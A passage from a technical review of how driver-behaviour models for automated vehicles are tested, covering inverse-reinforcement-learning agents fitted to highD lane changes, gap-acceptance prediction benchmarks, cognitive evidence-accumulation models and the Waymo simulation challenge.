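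The controller comes from Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*. It relies on people reacting to the automated car. For example, the car may inch forward at a junction to find out whether the other driver will let it through, or reverse to make the other driver go first. Sadigh, in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes planning as a game in which the automated car leads and the human follows, and the driver model predicts the human's moves. If the model were wrong, the car would plan around reactions that don't happen. Sadigh's team learned the model from people in a driving simulator, and Siebinga and colleagues knew of no test of such a controller's model against natural traffic.

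### Learning a reward from one lane change

The model assumes that a driver acts to maximise a reward, a running score for speed, position and distance from other vehicles. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from the driver's recorded movements to the reward that best explains them. The researcher chooses the terms of the reward in advance, and the method learns only their weights, which say how much each term matters to that driver. Siebinga and colleagues used four terms:

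| Term | Value | Weight expected of a sensible driver |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | (v − v_d)², the squared difference from the desired speed | Negative |
| Lane keeping | exp(−c(y − y_lane)²), highest at the lane centre | Positive |
| Road edge | exp(−c(y − y_edge)²), highest just outside the road | Negative |
| Collision | A bell-shaped hill centred on the other vehicle, long and narrow | Negative |

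Here v is speed and y is sideways position. A driver's desired speed v_d is unknown, so the researchers used the highest speed in that driver's recording. The constant c and the length and width of the collision hill are the same for every driver.

The fitting method comes from Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*. It assumes that drivers usually, but not always, choose high-reward actions:

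P(actions) ∝ exp(total reward)

If one course of action has a total reward one unit higher than another, the first is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely. Comparing the recorded path with every possible alternative would take too much computation, so the method examines only how the reward changes close to the recorded path. It looks for weights that make the total reward fall steeply with any small deviation from this path. The driver's overall plan need not be optimal. Levine and Koltun give the example of a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly but chooses a poor route.

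Siebinga and colleagues fitted a separate set of weights to each recorded lane change. They call the model with one such set an agent, so each agent simulates one driver in one scene.

### The recordings and the workflow

The recordings come from highD, which Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018) describe in *The highD Dataset*. In 2017 and 2018, they flew a camera drone beside motorways at six places around Cologne and extracted the paths of 110,000 vehicles. Drivers could hardly see the drone, so it probably did not affect their driving. But each recording covers only about 420 metres of road, a typical vehicle is in view for 13.6 seconds, and they filmed only in sunny, windless weather between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. Traffic was much faster than in the Californian recordings, where no vehicle averaged more than 75 km/h.

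The workflow of Siebinga and colleagues has three steps:

1. Select comparable scenes from natural traffic, preferably recorded without the drivers' knowledge.
2. Check which manoeuvre the model carries out (tactical behaviour).
3. Check how it carries out that manoeuvre, for example with what safety margins (operational behaviour).

Step 2 identifies crashes that a small displacement error would hide. It comes before step 3 because safety margins depend on the manoeuvre. A gap that is normal just before overtaking would be dangerous if the driver kept it for a minute. Step 3 therefore compares lane changes only with other lane changes and following only with other following, and it excludes agents that crashed.

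For the first step, the researchers selected every vehicle with a single lane change to the left. They excluded changes to the right because German drivers must return to the right lane when it is free, and the reward does not represent that rule. They also left out three of the 60 recordings, which contain a merging lane. The remaining 57 gave 5,581 lane changes.

Many of these lane changes are probably incomplete. Krajewski and colleagues count more than 11,000 lane changes in highD, but only 5,600 begin and end within view. Drivers who move left to overtake usually move back, so the complete changes cannot nearly all be to the left. Some scenes must therefore begin when the car is already changing lanes, which leaves little of the driver's decision for a model to reproduce.

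### Lane changes the model could not fit

The fitting failed for 2,302 of the 5,581 lane changes (41%), apparently because of the speed term. If its weight is positive, the driver gains reward by moving away from the desired speed in either direction, so the recorded path lies in a valley of the reward and the likelihood formula is undefined. In 97% of the failed cases, the speed term dominated the first step of the fit and pushed its weight towards positive values. This happened in none of 100 randomly sampled successful fits.

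Setting the desired speed to the highest recorded speed makes this more likely. Every driver is then at or below the desired speed throughout the recording, so a driver who slows down behind a lorry before overtaking moves further from the desired speed. The fitting method can infer from this a preference for the wrong speed.

Levine and Koltun anticipated the valley problem. They add an artificial term that initially turns every valley into a peak, then gradually reduce its weight to zero. Siebinga and colleagues do not describe using this term. They suggest that restricting the speed weight to negative values might have fixed the failed fits, and leave this for later work.

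All the published percentages exclude the failed cases. With those cases included, the model reproduced 1,318 of 5,581 lane changes, or 24%, instead of the reported 40%.

### Which manoeuvre the agents chose

Each of the 3,279 successfully fitted agents started from its driver's initial position and drove for the length of the recording. The researchers then assigned it to the first matching row of this table:

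| Outcome | Agents | Share of agents | Share of human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 875 | 26.7% | 0% |
| Off the road | 493 | 15.0% | 0% |
| Lane change | 1,318 | 40.2% | 100% |
| Car following | 593 | 18.1% | 0% |

Collisions take priority over other outcomes because a controller would brake or swerve to avoid a predicted collision, whatever else the model predicted. If an agent changed lane and then hit something, the outcome therefore counts as a collision.

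Siebinga and colleagues count car following as desirable, although no human driver in the selected scenes stayed in lane, because their definition covers anything people do in natural traffic. By that standard, 58.3% of the agents behaved acceptably, while 40.2% did what the human driver they modelled had done. A controller that must decide whether to let a particular car in needs the second figure, because it measures prediction rather than plausibility.

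Some of the 875 collisions may be artefacts of log replay. In the recording, the driver behind could close the gap once the human had moved left, so the replayed car may run into an agent that stays in the lane. The check counts any overlap between two vehicles, whoever is at fault. Counting rear-end impacts by replayed cars separately would show how many collisions arose this way. This effect cannot explain the 493 departures from the road.

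### How the agents changed lane

For the operational check, Siebinga and colleagues measured the time gap and the inverse TTC at the moment the car's centre crossed the lane marking:

inverse TTC = (own speed − speed of vehicle ahead) / distance ahead

Inverse TTC removes the jump between the TTC values of +500 and −500 seconds in the Californian study by converting them to +0.002 and −0.002 per second. A higher inverse TTC means more danger.

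| At the lane change | Human drivers | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Mean inverse TTC | 0.19 per second | 0.47 per second |
| Equivalent TTC | 5.3 s | 2.1 s |
| Mean time gap | 1.05 s | 0.85 s |

The agents pulled out later than human drivers and closer to the vehicle ahead. A controller using this model would predict more aggressive driving than people actually show, so it might become too cautious.

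The comparison uses 1,076 agents, each paired with its own driver, and both differences are far too large to be due to chance. But the averages may exaggerate how unusual a typical agent was. The reported Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, is only 0.30 for inverse TTC. Since the means differ by 0.28 per second, the standard deviation must be about 0.9, well above either mean. A few extreme cases can have this effect. An agent that crosses the marking with a TTC of 0.1 seconds has an inverse TTC of 10 per second, about 50 times the human average. The median would show whether most agents cut in too late or only a minority.

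The evidence on car following is weaker. People following another car tend to drift slightly above and below a preferred distance, whereas most of the agents that stayed in lane closed up on the vehicle ahead and tailgated it. The selected scenes contained no human car following, so the researchers took 55 illustrative human examples from elsewhere in highD. Some of the difference may therefore come from the agents being in scenes where a real driver had chosen to overtake.

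### Why the agents hit the car ahead

To find the cause of the crashes, the researchers watched randomly selected agents in a visualisation tool. Many of the agents that crashed had learned from a driver who moved close to another vehicle while changing lane. The collision term depends only on distance, so it cannot distinguish safe moves of this kind from dangerous ones.

For example, a driver might be travelling at 30 metres per second, 40 metres behind a lorry moving at 22 metres per second. In the left lane, a car 15 metres ahead is travelling at 32 metres per second. Moving left is sensible, because the driver would reach the lorry in under 5 seconds while the car is pulling away. But if the collision hill has a lengthwise standard deviation of 15 metres, one of the two best values the researchers found, then once the driver is behind the car, its collision term is about 20 times the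 lorry's. The fit can explain the move only by giving the collision term a low weight, as if the driver cared little about collisions.

The agent then starts in the same scene with this low weight. The left lane still scores worse than the right, so the agent stays behind the lorry. The collision term should make it brake as it closes in, but the weight is too low, and the agent drives into the lorry. Siebinga and colleagues point out that with hand-picked weights, the agent would probably only have mistimed the lane change, even with the same badly designed term in its reward.

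The researchers recommend replacing distance with a measure such as time to collision (TTC), and expect other models with distance-based collision terms to fail in the same way. They think more data from each driver would not help much, because the fault lies in the collision terms. This explanation fits the examples, but the article does not report how many of the 875 collisions it covers. The researchers have all the fitted weights, so they could test the explanation by checking whether agents that crashed have lower collision weights than agents that did not.

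### Selecting scenes by their outcome

The researchers tested only scenes in which the human driver changed lane. A model that always changed lane would therefore agree with the humans in every case, as long as it did not crash. In highD as a whole, Krajewski and colleagues found only 0.10 lane changes per vehicle, so the same model would predict at least ten times too many drivers changing lane.

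The selection can also make a good model look bad. Suppose 1,000 drivers approach a slower vehicle in situations that look the same, and 300 of them overtake. A perfect model would give each driver a 30% chance of overtaking. If the analyst keeps only the 300 scenes in which the driver overtook, the model's simulated drivers overtake in about 90 of them, and the model appears to miss 70% of lane changes.

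Weather forecasting has this problem too. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) notes that the public tends to judge forecasts only after an extreme event, which makes even skilful forecasts look like failures. *Beyond the record* (2026) explains that an ideal forecast is right on average over all cases. If an analyst keeps only the cases in which the outcome exceeded some threshold, the average outcome rises but the forecasts stay the same, so they appear too low. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that forecasters who know about such a test have a reason to exaggerate. A developer whose driver model is scored only on lane changes has the same incentive to make it change lane too often.

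For the highD agents, the problem affects the 40.2% figure more than the crashes. Their weights were fitted to the same lane changes they had to reproduce, so a sound model should have managed far more than 40%. For a model that had never seen these drivers, the same figure could be excellent or poor, depending on how predictable the lane changes were. The crashes and road departures are errors however the data were selected, since no human driver crashed or left the road.

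Siebinga and colleagues recommend selecting scenes by broad category, such as all lane changes or all unprotected left turns, rather than hand-picking them. Scenes of drivers turning left across traffic may include decisions both to go and to wait, but a set of lane changes leaves out drivers who chose to stay in their lane.

The remedy is to select scenes by how they begin. Siebinga's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Communication-Enabled Interactions in Highway Traffic*, does this with highD, using a method that finds traffic scenes similar to a given one and compares what the drivers did next. In similar situations, some drivers slowed down behind a slower vehicle and others changed lane, and those who slowed down braked by different amounts. Researchers could run a model from the same starting scenes and compare its behaviour with this variation, both in which manoeuvre drivers chose and in how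 they carried it out.

### Fitted scenes and a horizon of 0.2 seconds

The agents drove in the same scenes they had learned from. Siebinga and colleagues defend this by arguing that the method treats human driving as imperfect, while the agent fully maximises the learned reward and may therefore behave differently. They also call it a best case for the model. This makes the failure more convincing, because an agent that crashes in the scene it was fitted to is unlikely to do better elsewhere. A success would have been much weaker evidence, since the weights and the desired speed both contain information from the lane change itself. A controller on the road has to predict a lane change before it happens, using weights learned from other data. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) comes closer to this, with 35 trajectories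 for learning the reward and another 15 for testing it.

In another respect, the test was far from a best case, because the agents planned only 0.2 seconds ahead (five video frames at highD's 25 frames per second). The researchers limited sideways acceleration to 1.63 metres per second squared, the highest value in the recordings. An agent travelling straight ahead can therefore move only about 3 centimetres sideways within its planning horizon, while a lane change takes about 4 metres. Each agent had access to the exact future paths of the vehicles around it, but used only the next 0.2 seconds of them. With such a short horizon, an agent cannot accept a brief disadvantage, such as squeezing into a busy left lane, to pass a lorry later.

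The five-step horizon came from the original controller, and Siebinga and colleagues kept highD's frame rate to avoid adding assumptions. Using every fifth frame would have extended the horizon to 1 second with the same number of steps. They list the short horizon as a limitation and leave longer ones for future work. Until someone tests them, it is unclear how many of the crashes come from the reward terms and how many from the short horizon. The result may therefore not hold for Sadigh's controller in its original form.

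The agents could also accelerate forwards at up to 20.06 metres per second squared, again the highest value in highD. This value is probably a tracking error, since it would take a car from a standstill to 100 km/h in 1.4 seconds, which no ordinary car can do. It allowed agents to close gaps faster than any real driver could.

### How accurate is accurate enough

Siebinga and colleagues set no limit on how far the model may deviate from human behaviour. They argue that each controller needs its own limit, because one controller may drive safely with predictions that would be dangerous in another. A developer could find the limit by feeding a controller predictions that deviate from human behaviour by known amounts and checking when it stops driving safely. Their study had no controller, so they could not do this. They recommend reporting the deviation even when a controller tolerates it,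 because others may want to reuse the model.

The direction of an error matters as well as its size. If the model predicts that a car will stay in its lane but the car changes lanes, the automated vehicle may accelerate into its path. If the model predicts a collision that doesn't happen, the vehicle brakes unnecessarily. The highD test shows that this model makes both kinds of error, but not how often either would occur in ordinary traffic, because all the scenes contained a lane change.

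Markkula and Dogar want models to be accurate where accuracy strongly affects the outcome of an interaction, and they consider the effect on the person interacting with the robot. People have a range of behaviours they prefer and a wider range they can manage. A robot with a slightly wrong model may push someone out of the preferred range, which is annoying or inefficient. In traffic, a worse model may push a driver out of the manageable range, for instance by leaving too little time to brake.

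A driver model also needs more abilities for some manoeuvres than for others. For car following, Markkula and Dogar think it may be enough for the model to keep speeds, gaps and accelerations within the human range and to react late occasionally, as people do. Lane changes and merging probably also require it to keep consistent goals, signal its intentions, respond to those of others and follow local customs about priority. They present this list as a hypothesis, and propose testing it by removing one ability at a time from a model to see whether its interactions with people change. The highD agents did not meet even the car-following standard, since many of them tailgated or crashed. With a horizon of 0.2 seconds, they also could not pursue a lasting goal such as overtaking.

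A model that never crashes can be as wrong as one that crashes too often. Punzo, Iannelli and colleagues (2026) note in *How do human factors affect the explanatory power of driver models?* that most car-following models assume perfect perception and decisions, so they cannot produce dangerous situations. They want models in which unsafe behaviour emerges about as often as it does on real roads, and argue for "risky tests", which a wrong model would be likely to fail. The highD test was risky in this sense for a model that crashes too often, but not for one that changes lane too often. None of the human drivers in its 5,581 scenes crashed, so there were too few scenes to tell whether a safer model crashes at the human rate.

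## Gap acceptance: a common test for prediction models

The highD test left out drivers who chose to stay in their lane. A better test includes both drivers who accept a gap and drivers who reject it. *Benchmarking Behavior Prediction Models in Gap Acceptance Scenarios* (Schumann, Kober and Zgonnikov, 2022) compares six prediction models on such scenes from German motorways, German roundabouts and a driving simulator, using the same metrics. For typical drivers, a simple logistic regression was the best of the models that predict only the decision. Two of the datasets also allow a test on the most unusual drivers at the last moment when a prediction is still useful, and no single model did substantially better than guessing on both.

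### Reducing an encounter to yes or no

Each encounter involves a priority car, which has the right of way, and a human driver who can go ahead of it or wait until it has passed. In practice, the priority car would be the automated vehicle that needs the prediction. The two paths overlap in a patch of road, and four moments describe the encounter:

- The gap opens when no other vehicle remains between the priority car and the patch.
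- The critical time is the last moment at which the priority car can still brake safely.
- The human driver enters the patch.
- The gap closes when the priority car reaches the patch.

A driver who enters before the gap closes has accepted it, and any other driver has rejected it. An acceptance after the critical time counts as critical, because the priority car may no longer have room to brake. The critical time is the moment at which

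time until the priority car arrives − time needed for braking = 0

The braking time assumes comfortable rather than emergency braking. For example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second and braking at 3 metres per second squared stops in 37.5 metres. At constant speed it would cover that distance in 2.5 seconds, so its critical time is 2.5 seconds before arrival.

Drivers choose where to change lanes on a motorway, so the patch has no fixed position. The benchmark moves the patch along with the driver's car until the car starts to enter the next lane.

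It is also hard to tell which motorway drivers have rejected a gap. In highD, 1,406 drivers accepted a gap and 7,026 did not, but many of those 7,026 may never have wanted to change lane. Schumann and colleagues made a restricted version that keeps a rejection only if the driver changed lane after the priority car had passed, or braked behind the vehicle ahead. This leaves 1,001 rejections and raises the share of accepted gaps from 17% to 58%. The acceptance rate therefore depends heavily on how a rejection is defined, and a model that matches the rate in one version will not match it in the other.

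### The moment of prediction

Predicting whether a driver will accept a gap is easy once the driver's car is moving, but may be impossible before the driver has decided. The benchmark uses three prediction moments: when the gap opens, when the gap has shrunk to a fixed size, and just before the critical time. At each moment, it keeps only encounters in which the driver has not yet entered the patch and the critical time has not passed, so the number of usable encounters varies. The table gives accepted and rejected gaps, with the median time left before the gap closes.

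| Dataset | When the gap opens | At a fixed size | Just before the critical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| highD, all lane-change encounters | 1,406 / 7,026 (8.9 s) | 461 / 1,568 (11.8 s) | 0 / 7,025 (0.8 s) |
| highD, restricted | 1,406 / 1,001 (12.9 s) | 392 / 241 (8.7 s) | 0 / 1,000 (0.7 s) |
| rounD, roundabouts | 662 / 917 (2.5 s) | 168 / 168 (2.9 s) | 33 / 913 (1.0 s) |
| L-GAP, left turns in a simulator | 703 / 724 (4.6 s) | 496 / 572 (3.5 s) | 369 / 723 (2.3 s) |

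None of the accepted lane changes remain in the last column, because drivers on these motorways left large safety margins. highD therefore cannot show whether a model predicts dangerous lane changes. At the roundabouts, only 33 of 662 accepted gaps remain, so a program that always predicted "wait" would be right in 913 of the 946 remaining cases, or 97%.

The moment of prediction can distort a comparison, as it does in the simulator data on left turns. Drivers there start from a standstill, so any movement almost reveals their decision. The models receive either two or ten time steps of past movement, but the recordings do not start before the gap opens. A model that needs ten steps must therefore predict later, when the driver has had more time to start moving. With two steps, predictions for left turns were the worst of the four datasets in 15 of 24 cases. With ten steps, they were better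 than those for both lane-change datasets in 12 of 24. Longer input generally improved predictions, but for left turns some of the improvement comes from predicting later.

### Converting probabilities into paths and back

Four of the six models output only the probability that the driver will accept the gap. Logistic regression passes a weighted sum of the inputs through an S-shaped curve. A random forest averages many decision trees, a deep belief network is a layered neural network, and the "metaheuristic" model combines the predictions of the other five. The other two models output whole paths. Trajectron++ is built around long short-term memory, like the network of Deo and Trivedi. AgentFormer uses the transformer design common in language models and has ten times as many adjustable parameters as Trajectron++.

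To compare them, the framework translates each kind of output into the other:

1. **From paths to a probability.** The model produces many equally likely paths. If 30 out of 100 enter the patch before the gap closes, the predicted probability of acceptance is 30%.
2. **From a probability to paths.** The framework trains two extra copies of Trajectron++, one on accepted gaps only and one on rejected gaps only. For a probability of 30%, it draws 30 paths from the first copy and 70 from the second. If the model also predicts when the driver will go, the draw favours paths with matching entry times. If it doesn't, the copy trained on accepted gaps supplies the times as well.

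The first conversion is simple counting, so decision scores compare the two kinds of model fairly. Displacement errors are a less fair comparison, because a logistic regression produces no paths of its own and most of its displacement error comes from the two copies of Trajectron++. Schumann and colleagues also tested whether a separate decision model improves Trajectron++'s paths. The benefit was mostly negligible, with some improvement in displacement error at roundabouts and in left turns.

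### Scoring a decision

Accuracy is the share of decisions a model predicts correctly, so a model can score well by always predicting the more common decision. On the full highD data, a model that always predicts no lane change when the gap opens is 83% accurate. The area under the curve (AUC) avoids this problem. It is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen accepted gap a higher predicted probability of acceptance than a randomly chosen rejected one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Models had a higher AUC on the restricted highD data than on the full data, but their accuracy was lower because neither decision has a large majority in the restricted data.

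Near the critical time, wrongly predicting that the driver will go makes the automated vehicle brake hard unnecessarily, while wrongly predicting that the driver will wait may lead to a crash. Schumann and colleagues therefore introduced the true negative rate under perfect recall (TNR-PR). It is the share of rejected gaps that a model still classifies correctly once its decision threshold is low enough to catch every accepted gap. Suppose three drivers pulled out, and the model had given them probabilities of 60%, 40% and 5% of doing so. The threshold then has to drop to 5%. If the model gave 30 of the 100 drivers who waited a probability below 5%, the TNR-PR is 30%, and the automated vehicle could avoid 30% of its unnecessary braking.

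TNR-PR depends entirely on the accepted gap to which the model gave the lowest probability of acceptance. A random test set with a fifth of the roundabout data contains only about seven critical acceptances, so one unusual driver can determine the result. Random predictions would score about 1 in 8 on average with seven acceptances, but about 1 in 75 with the roughly 74 from the simulator. TNR-PR values from the two datasets are therefore not directly comparable.

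### Typical drivers and unusual drivers

Schumann and colleagues divided the data in two ways, each time keeping 20% for testing. One split was random. The other put the most unusual decisions into the test set, namely the smallest gaps that drivers accepted and the largest that they rejected.

In the random splits, logistic regression had the best AUC of the decision-only models in all 16 combinations of dataset, prediction time and input length, but in the unusual-case splits it was best in only 2. All models did worse on the unusual cases, and the critical-time results were close to random guessing.

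One reason is that the unusual-case split also changes the training data. It removes the hasty drivers and the very patient ones, which makes drivers look more consistent than they are. A model fitted to the remaining data will have an acceptance curve that rises too steeply.

The other reason is the forecaster's dilemma from the highD test, since this split selects test cases by their outcome. Suppose the test set contains drivers who went at 3 seconds and drivers who waited at 7. A model with a perfect acceptance curve might give the first group a 5% chance of going and the second a 98% chance. Its AUC would be 0, far worse than guessing. The model could do better only by using information other than gap size, such as whether the car is already rolling forward. The unusual-case split is useful for comparing models, but a poor score on it does not show that a model has the wrong acceptance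 curve.

Several other results suggest that small datasets favour simple models. Trajectron++ consistently beat AgentFormer, although AgentFormer had done better on pedestrian data, and Schumann and colleagues suspect that AgentFormer, the larger model, overfitted. For lane changes, a decision-only model had the best AUC in all 16 cases, while decision-only and trajectory models were about equal on roundabouts and left turns. The prediction horizon may explain this difference, because errors in a predicted path grow with time and the lane-change predictions reach about 10 seconds ahead, compared with less than 5 for the others. But the evidence for an effect of the horizon is modest, since predictions with less time left had the better AUC in 59 of 96 comparisons, where chance would give 48.

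### High accuracy with the wrong acceptance curve

Neither accuracy nor AUC shows how often a model predicts that drivers will accept a short gap. In this invented example, 1,000 drivers meet gaps of different sizes, and the model predicts that they accept every gap of 5 seconds or more and reject all shorter ones.

| Gap | Drivers | Humans who go | Predicted to go | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
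| 2 s | 300 | 3 | 0 | 297 |
| 3 s | 200 | 10 | 0 | 190 |
| 4 s | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| 5 s | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 6 s | 100 | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| 7 s | 200 | 196 | 200 | 196 |
| Total | 1,000 | 359 | 400 | 893 |

The model predicts 89% of decisions correctly, and its total of 400 accepted gaps is not far from the 359 that people accepted. But 33 people pulled out into gaps of 4 seconds or less, and the model predicts none of them. An automated vehicle has to brake for these drivers. A simulator that drew each decision at random with exactly the human probabilities would produce 33 of these decisions on average, but it would predict only 85% of individual decisions correctly.

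AUC misses a different kind of error, because it depends only on the order of the predictions. In the same example, a model that gave every gap a tenth of its true probability would have an AUC of 0.96, the same as a model with the perfect curve, but its simulated drivers would hardly ever go. The expected calibration error detects this. It groups predictions of similar probability, compares the average prediction in each group with the share of drivers who went, and averages the differences. For this model it would be 0.32.

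Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) found the same combination in trained models using *STEP*, the 12-dataset successor to the gap-acceptance benchmark. They tested four path predictors at the German roundabouts after training them on either Argoverse 2, a large set of recordings mostly from the US, or other roundabout data from the same German dataset. The displacement error is for the closest of six predicted paths.

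| Model | Training data | Displacement error (m) | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | US | 3.06 | 0.984 | 0.420 |
| | German | 1.74 | 0.990 | 0.419 |
| FJMP | US | 5.81 | 0.966 | 0.419 |
| | German | 2.02 | 0.990 | 0.259 |
| AutoBot | US | 5.00 | 0.974 | 0.499 |
| | German | 1.65 | 0.986 | 0.421 |
| Wayformer | US | 3.21 | 0.978 | 0.500 |
| | German | 1.36 | 0.974 | 0.500 |

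All the models rank the gaps almost perfectly, but none gives trustworthy probabilities. Several calibration errors are almost exactly 0.5, which may point to a limit in the calculation, so the precise values deserve some caution. Displacement error is a poor guide to how well a model predicts the decisions. When trained on German data, FJMP predicts paths least accurately but ties for the best AUC and has the lowest calibration error. Schumann and colleagues suggest that it benefits from predicting all the vehicles in a scene together.

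The move from the US to Germany made displacement errors 1.8 to 3 times as large, while AUC fell by at most 0.024 and rose slightly for Wayformer. The order in which cars go seems to depend on distances and speeds that work the same way in both countries, unlike the shape of a path through a roundabout. In a further experiment with nine different splits of the Argoverse 2 data, some models' scores changed a lot with the choice of test set. A small lead on one fixed test set is therefore weak evidence that a model is better.

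A direct comparison of acceptance curves would avoid these problems. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) does this for pedestrians, with 100 simulated trials for each combination of vehicle speed and arrival time. Even 100 trials give an imprecise estimate for short gaps, since 5 acceptances is compatible with a true rate from 2% to 11%. The 2022 benchmark does not compare curves, but Schumann (2022) published the results from every stage in *Data and Results for the Benchmark of Gap Acceptance Models*, so other researchers could make that comparison.

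### A cognitive model as a competitor

Learned models have few critical acceptances to learn from. One response is to build assumptions about human perception and decisions into the model. Schumann, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic*, did this with the Commotions model, which researchers had developed to explain how road users interact. At each moment, a simulated driver goes through these steps:

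1. **Perceive.** The driver observes the other car's position with random error and combines the observation with earlier ones by Bayes' rule.
2. **List the options.** For each possible change of speed, and for either car going first, the model works out a pair of future paths that avoids a collision.
3. **Value them.** Each pair loses points for hard braking or acceleration, delay and breaking traffic rules. The simulated driver estimates its value for both people.
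4. **Consider the other driver.** An option counts for more if the other driver is likely to play along, and the model assumes that people are more likely to do what is good for them.
5. **Accumulate evidence.** The driver adds up these values over time and changes speed only when another action has become clearly better.

The perception errors are random, so repeated runs end differently. The predicted probability of acceptance is the share of runs in which the driver goes first.

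The original model covered only straight roads that cross at a right angle. Schumann and colleagues converted each real encounter into two distances to the shared patch and made the calculation about 10,000 times faster. They compared the model with Trajectron++ and logistic regression on the roundabouts, the simulated left turns and a second simulator dataset with crossing traffic. All three models received only two time steps of the two cars' movement. They used ten random splits and one split with the most unusual decisions in the test set. The table shows the number of statistically significant differences.

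| Cognitive model compared with | Comparisons | Random splits: better / worse | Unusual cases: better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, displacement error | 3 | 3 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Trajectron++, decision scores | 8 | 1 / 2 | 0 / 2 |
| Logistic regression, displacement error | 3 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Logistic regression, decision scores | 8 | 1 / 2 | 6 / 0 |

On random roundabout splits, the average displacement error was 1.08 metres for the cognitive model, 1.43 for Trajectron++ and 1.33 for logistic regression. The cognitive model's paths also come from the two copies of Trajectron++, so its lower error probably comes from predicting both whether and when a driver will go.

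The most interesting result is in the last row. The cognitive model was no better than logistic regression on typical drivers, but on unusual ones it did better in six of eight comparisons and worse in none. A model with a fixed structure can use thousands of ordinary decisions to estimate how much error there is in a driver's perception or how much delay matters, and apply the estimates to short gaps, whereas logistic regression can only extend its curve. This suggests that theory can partly replace missing examples, but Trajectron++ has no such theory and still did at least as well on the unusual cases. It may have had an advantage because it received positions in two dimensions. When Schumann and colleagues gave logistic regression the same extra information, it did significantly better in 3 of 8 random-split comparisons on the roundabouts and left turns.

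Two choices in the study make the cognitive model look somewhat better than it should. Schumann and colleagues tried 16 versions of it and picked the best using the same kinds of test set as in the final comparison. They also picked different versions for different scores. The version with the lower displacement error gave less varied predictions and was worse at predicting decisions, which is another case of the averaging problem.

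It is also unclear which part of the theory helps. The versions in which the priority car kept a constant speed did as well as those in which both drivers reacted, and more often did better on unusual cases. Bontje and colleagues note that the study did not test what evidence accumulation itself adds. In the 28 publications they reviewed, evidence accumulation models did not consistently outperform others. At least one of the reviewers was a co-author on 23 of these publications, so they had little reason to be harsh.

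The Commotions model is also limited in practice because it handles only two vehicles and its equations do not allow the gradient-based training that makes neural networks efficient. *Akkumula* (2025) combines the two approaches by building evidence-accumulation driver models from spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in discrete pulses.

### Overtaking, junctions and roundabouts

Decision times can separate models that acceptance rates cannot. Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov (2023), in *A cognitive process approach to modeling gap acceptance in overtaking*, fitted eight evidence-accumulation models to 1,758 decisions by drivers in a simulator, who had to overtake a slow car before an oncoming one arrived. In each model, evidence x changes as

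dx/dt = s(t) + noise, with s(t) = α(arrival time + β × distance − θ)

where arrival time and distance refer to the oncoming car. A gap larger than the critical value θ pushes x up towards "overtake", and a smaller one pushes it down towards "stay". The driver decides when x reaches one of two boundaries. Some versions also let the driver's own initial speed affect s, the boundaries or the starting point of x.

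Six of the eight versions reproduced how acceptance rose with distance and speed. Only three also reproduced all the patterns in response times, and all three had a starting point that moved towards "overtake" at higher speeds. Mohammad and colleagues fitted and evaluated the models on the same decisions, but Bontje and colleagues report that a 2024 study with new overtaking data also found a better fit with a speed-dependent starting point.

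A model can predict single decisions at junctions well and still get the order of cars wrong over a longer period. *Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* trained a small network on the speeds and distances of pairs of cars at a junction in Aachen. The network classified 94.5% of single decisions correctly, compared with 86.0% for the rule in the traffic simulator SUMO. When its decisions controlled simulated cars for 10 seconds, only 83.6% of pairs crossed in the right order. Early mistakes can accumulate in this closed-loop test. The single-decision figure also includes video frames from just before a car enters, when the decision is easy to predict.

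The camera showed only 35 metres of the main road on each side, which a car at 50 km/h covers in about 2.5 seconds, much less than the critical gap. The researchers extended each car's path 6 seconds into the past, assuming constant speed. Much of a 5-second gap in these data therefore depends on that assumption, and a network trained on them may have learned it along with the drivers' behaviour.

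*ROSA* (2026), a speed-advice system for roundabouts, shows that displacement error is a poor measure of how well a model predicts events. Adding information about each vehicle's intended exit lowered the average displacement error at five seconds from 1.29 to 1.10 metres. It also raised precision (the share of predicted events that happened) from 0.56 to 0.75 and recall (the share of actual events that the model predicted) from 0.47 to 0.75 for events at the roundabout's entries. Only 11.6% of samples contained such an event, so averaging over all vehicles hides most of this improvement.

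Researchers can also estimate an acceptance curve for a model that was never trained on driving trajectories. *CARE Drive* (2026) fitted a logistic regression to a vision-language model's decisions about overtaking a cyclist. The time to collision with oncoming traffic had the strongest effect, but a vehicle behind also raised the probability of overtaking from 12% to 35% in the most restrictive conditions. Human drivers may also feel pressure from a vehicle behind, and fitting the same regression to their decisions would show whether the effect is as large for them as for the model.

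Human acceptance curves are not fixed either, and they may depend on which vehicle recorded them. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) examined recordings from Waymo's automated cars in San Francisco and Phoenix. Drivers cutting in accepted a median gap of 7.58 metres in front of the automated car, compared with 9.57 metres in front of a human-driven vehicle. They may be bolder because they expect the automated car to yield, but the automated car also keeps a larger distance from the vehicle ahead, which leaves more room to cut in. A model trained on these recordings would learn a mixture of the two behaviours and could match the human statistics in the data while being too bold in traffic without automated cars.

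## The Waymo simulation challenge: a realism score built from event statistics

The gap-acceptance benchmark tests one decision by one driver, but a traffic simulator has to produce the behaviour of everyone in a scene. A widely used test of this is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which the driverless taxi company Waymo has run since 2023. Sim agents are simulated road users. The challenge gives each simulator a realism score from 0 to 1, based on features such as speed, time to collision (TTC), collisions and red-light violations. The score covers events that displacement error ignores, but it does not show whether simulated drivers have near-misses or change lane as often as human drivers do.

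### Thirty-two versions of the next eight seconds

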